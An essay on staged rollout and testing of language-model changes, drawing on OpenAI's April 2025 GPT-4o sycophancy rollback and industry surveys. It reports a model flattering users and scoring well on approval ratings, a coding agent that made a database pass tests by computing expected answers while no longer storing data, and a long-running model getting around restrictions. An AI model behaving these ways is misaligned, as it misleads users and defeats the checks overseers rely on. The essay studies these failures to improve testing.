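The published evidence for language models is mostly about tests before release. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) followed an in-house marketing assistant through 38 test runs. An automatic gate rejected two versions, and it would have passed both without its measure of how often answers cited evidence. Maiorano used the gate's own measures to judge how bad the two versions were, so the study can't show how many failures the gate prevented among users. In a simpler example from *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), removing a policy reminder from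 a prompt raised the measured rate of policy violations from 0.00 to 0.12. The test caught this, and the remedy was to undo the edit.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had changed the model itself, so this was not drift in the sense used here. The case is still relevant because OpenAI checked the update with the same kinds of test and trial that a developer would use for a new prompt.

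OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why OpenAI released the update. Tests before release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured flattery, and OpenAI decided to trust the positive results.

The full release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. The rollback kept the episode to less than a week, but the trial before the full release had failed to prevent it.

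A larger trial might have failed too, because OpenAI judged trials using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had also added such ratings to the signals it trained the model on. A model trained to win approval will tend to score well on approval, so the ratings weren't an independent check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

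OpenAI also believes the flattery may have been caused by a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse. This part of the problem does involve added context, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory increased flattery in general.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would block a launch over bad behaviour even when the numbers looked good, and would give more weight to hands-on testing. These changes are sensible, but the account doesn't include how often expert testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they had doubts about most updates, their doubts about this one would have been weak evidence of a problem.

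### What companies do in practice

Many companies limit what their agents can do instead of relying on tests alone. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams, focusing on 86 systems in use or on trial. Among these, 68% took at most about ten steps before a person intervened. People checked the results in 74% of systems and another model did so in 52%, with some using both. Only 60 respondents answered the question about steps and 31 the question about checking, so these percentages are rough.

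Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no fixed set of test cases with expected answers. They relied on live comparisons between versions, user feedback and monitoring. Interviewed teams also described releasing agents to their own employees first, since mistakes there do less harm and experts are nearby to notice them. Limits on steps and prompt length probably prevent some drift as well. An agent that stops after ten steps doesn't build up a very long history, and 52% of the systems had prompts of under 500 tokens.

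LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a late-2025 survey with 1,340 responses, found that only 52.4% of organisations ran tests on fixed cases and 37.3% evaluated their agents in live use. LangChain sells tools for both, so it has an interest in showing that companies need them. A 2026 article excerpted by Machine Learning Times reports that only about a quarter of enterprises check the quality of live results in real time. If a company doesn't measure the results, releasing a change gradually mainly delays any harm.

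All the Microsoft teams interviewed for *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024) used canary releases, a form of gradual rollout, but only 36.7% of respondents had adopted controlled comparisons to track changes such as prompt updates.

Testing before release misses some failures. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August survey of 140 VentureBeat readers and panel members. Among those whose organisations test before release, 61% said that at least one AI feature had passed testing and then failed customers within the past year. The figure doesn't measure how often features fail after passing, because a company with one failure in 500 releases counts the same as one with ten failures in ten.

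The same survey suggests companies are becoming more cautious. Among organisations with autonomous agents, the share that expected to keep human approval for changes rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. Respondents were self-selected and differed between the two months, so part of the rise may reflect who answered.

A survey by the communications company Sinch found that 74% of large enterprises had rolled back AI agents (*Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*). The figure doesn't show whether staged release often helped companies catch faults early or whether they noticed them only after many customers had suffered.

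### Objections and replies

A test can't catch a failure it doesn't cover, which is a fair criticism but mostly an argument for adding a live stage. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells the case of a coding agent that made a simple database about six times faster. The database passed its tests but had stopped storing data. The test values followed a pattern, so the agent had the database calculate the expected answers instead. Real users' data wouldn't follow that pattern, so a small live release would probably have exposed the fault within hours.

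Test cases also stop being fresh evidence about a change once developers have used the results to revise it, as Lonkar (2026) points out in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*. The shop should therefore set some cases aside and never use them to edit the prompt. Lonkar's framework, much like the shop's procedure, combines fresh tests with a small live trial, but Lonkar has not tested it on a real agent.

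Live trials can also miss failures if they end too soon. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a new prompt 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. That is long enough to notice a sudden rise in errors, but some results take weeks to appear. Pan and colleagues describe AI agents in insurance whose mistakes show up only as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Even at Meta, some faults become visible only after hours of traffic, and the company can't wait indefinitely because other changes are queued.

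The shop can simulate long conversations before release and keep checking results after everyone has the new version. A limited release can also reveal problems in long sessions if it lasts long enough. Earlier tests missed Bing's trouble with long chats and the unauthorised actions of OpenAI's long-running model, but both came to light while access was still restricted.

When several changes overlap, even a good trial may not reveal which one caused the harm, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. The usual response is to release one change at a time, which also tests combinations to some extent because each new block joins those already in place. But testing a combination can still miss problems that the tests don't measure. In April 2025, OpenAI evaluated the combined model but missed its flattery because it had no test for it.

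Users' ratings can make this worse by rewarding the fault. A customer who was wrongly promised a refund will probably rate the assistant highly. The shop can still use low ratings to find problems, but it should judge answers by whether they match its policy. It should also have staff read a sample of conversations and let them stop a release. Their judgement may be vague or inconsistent, though, and each false alarm delays a change that might have helped customers.

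A small release also exposes real people to whatever is wrong, though releasing to 5% of customers is clearly better than releasing to everyone. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* suggests that organisations first run high-risk features silently. After the April update, OpenAI planned to add a phase in which volunteers test new versions.

Neither method removes the problem completely. Silent running can't show how people respond to the new replies, and volunteers may differ from ordinary users. For an assistant that issues refunds, a cap on each payment makes the remaining risk tolerable. For a chatbot that might mishandle a conversation about suicide, live use with even a small share of users is not an acceptable way to look for serious faults. The developer has to look for them with simulated users and experts first, and use the live release only to catch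 faults those tests missed.

Some developers may expect stronger models to make staged rollout unnecessary. Some evidence supports this, since newer models can include thousands of required words in a report and find one passage among a million tokens. If the shop's model passes every test with fifty instructions, the shop could reasonably add the next fifty in larger blocks.

But a stronger model can also fail in new ways. OpenAI's long-running model found ways around restrictions that had stopped earlier models. Pan and colleagues report that moving to a newer model can break a working agent, so some teams keep old models running alongside new ones. Companies also tend to give stronger models longer tasks and more authority, which makes each remaining failure more harmful. On the other hand, rarer failures take more conversations to detect, so testing trivial changes may not be worth the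 effort.

### Which failures the method should catch

Whether the shop notices a fault during a trial depends on how often the fault occurs and how often someone recognises it. If it occurs in a share p of conversations and staff recognise a share q of those cases, the chance that they notice it at least once in n independent conversations is

P(noticed) = 1 − (1 − pq)<sup>n</sup>.

Suppose the shop gives a new version 5% of its 2,000 daily conversations for two weeks, which is 1,400 conversations, and staff recognise only one in ten cases of a fault. They have a 94% chance of noticing a fault that occurs in one conversation in 50, but only about a 3% chance if it occurs in one in 5,000. Even if staff recognised every case, their chance of noticing the rarer fault would be only 24%.

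Staged rollout should therefore catch faults that are frequent, appear early and are easy to recognise, such as replies in the wrong language or repeated failures to look up an order. Noticing a fault gives the shop a reason to compare the two versions, but doesn't prove that the new version caused the fault.

Staged rollout is likely to miss rare faults, and it will miss any fault that appears only after the trial ends. It can also miss a common fault if nobody recognises it as one. ChatGPT's flattery was common enough to be obvious within days of the full release, but it earned good ratings in the trial. The assistant's mistake about the blender could also go unnoticed, because a customer who gets the warranty rule in a confident, polite reply has no reason to complain. Someone at the shop would have to compare the reply with the returns policy to catch the mistake.
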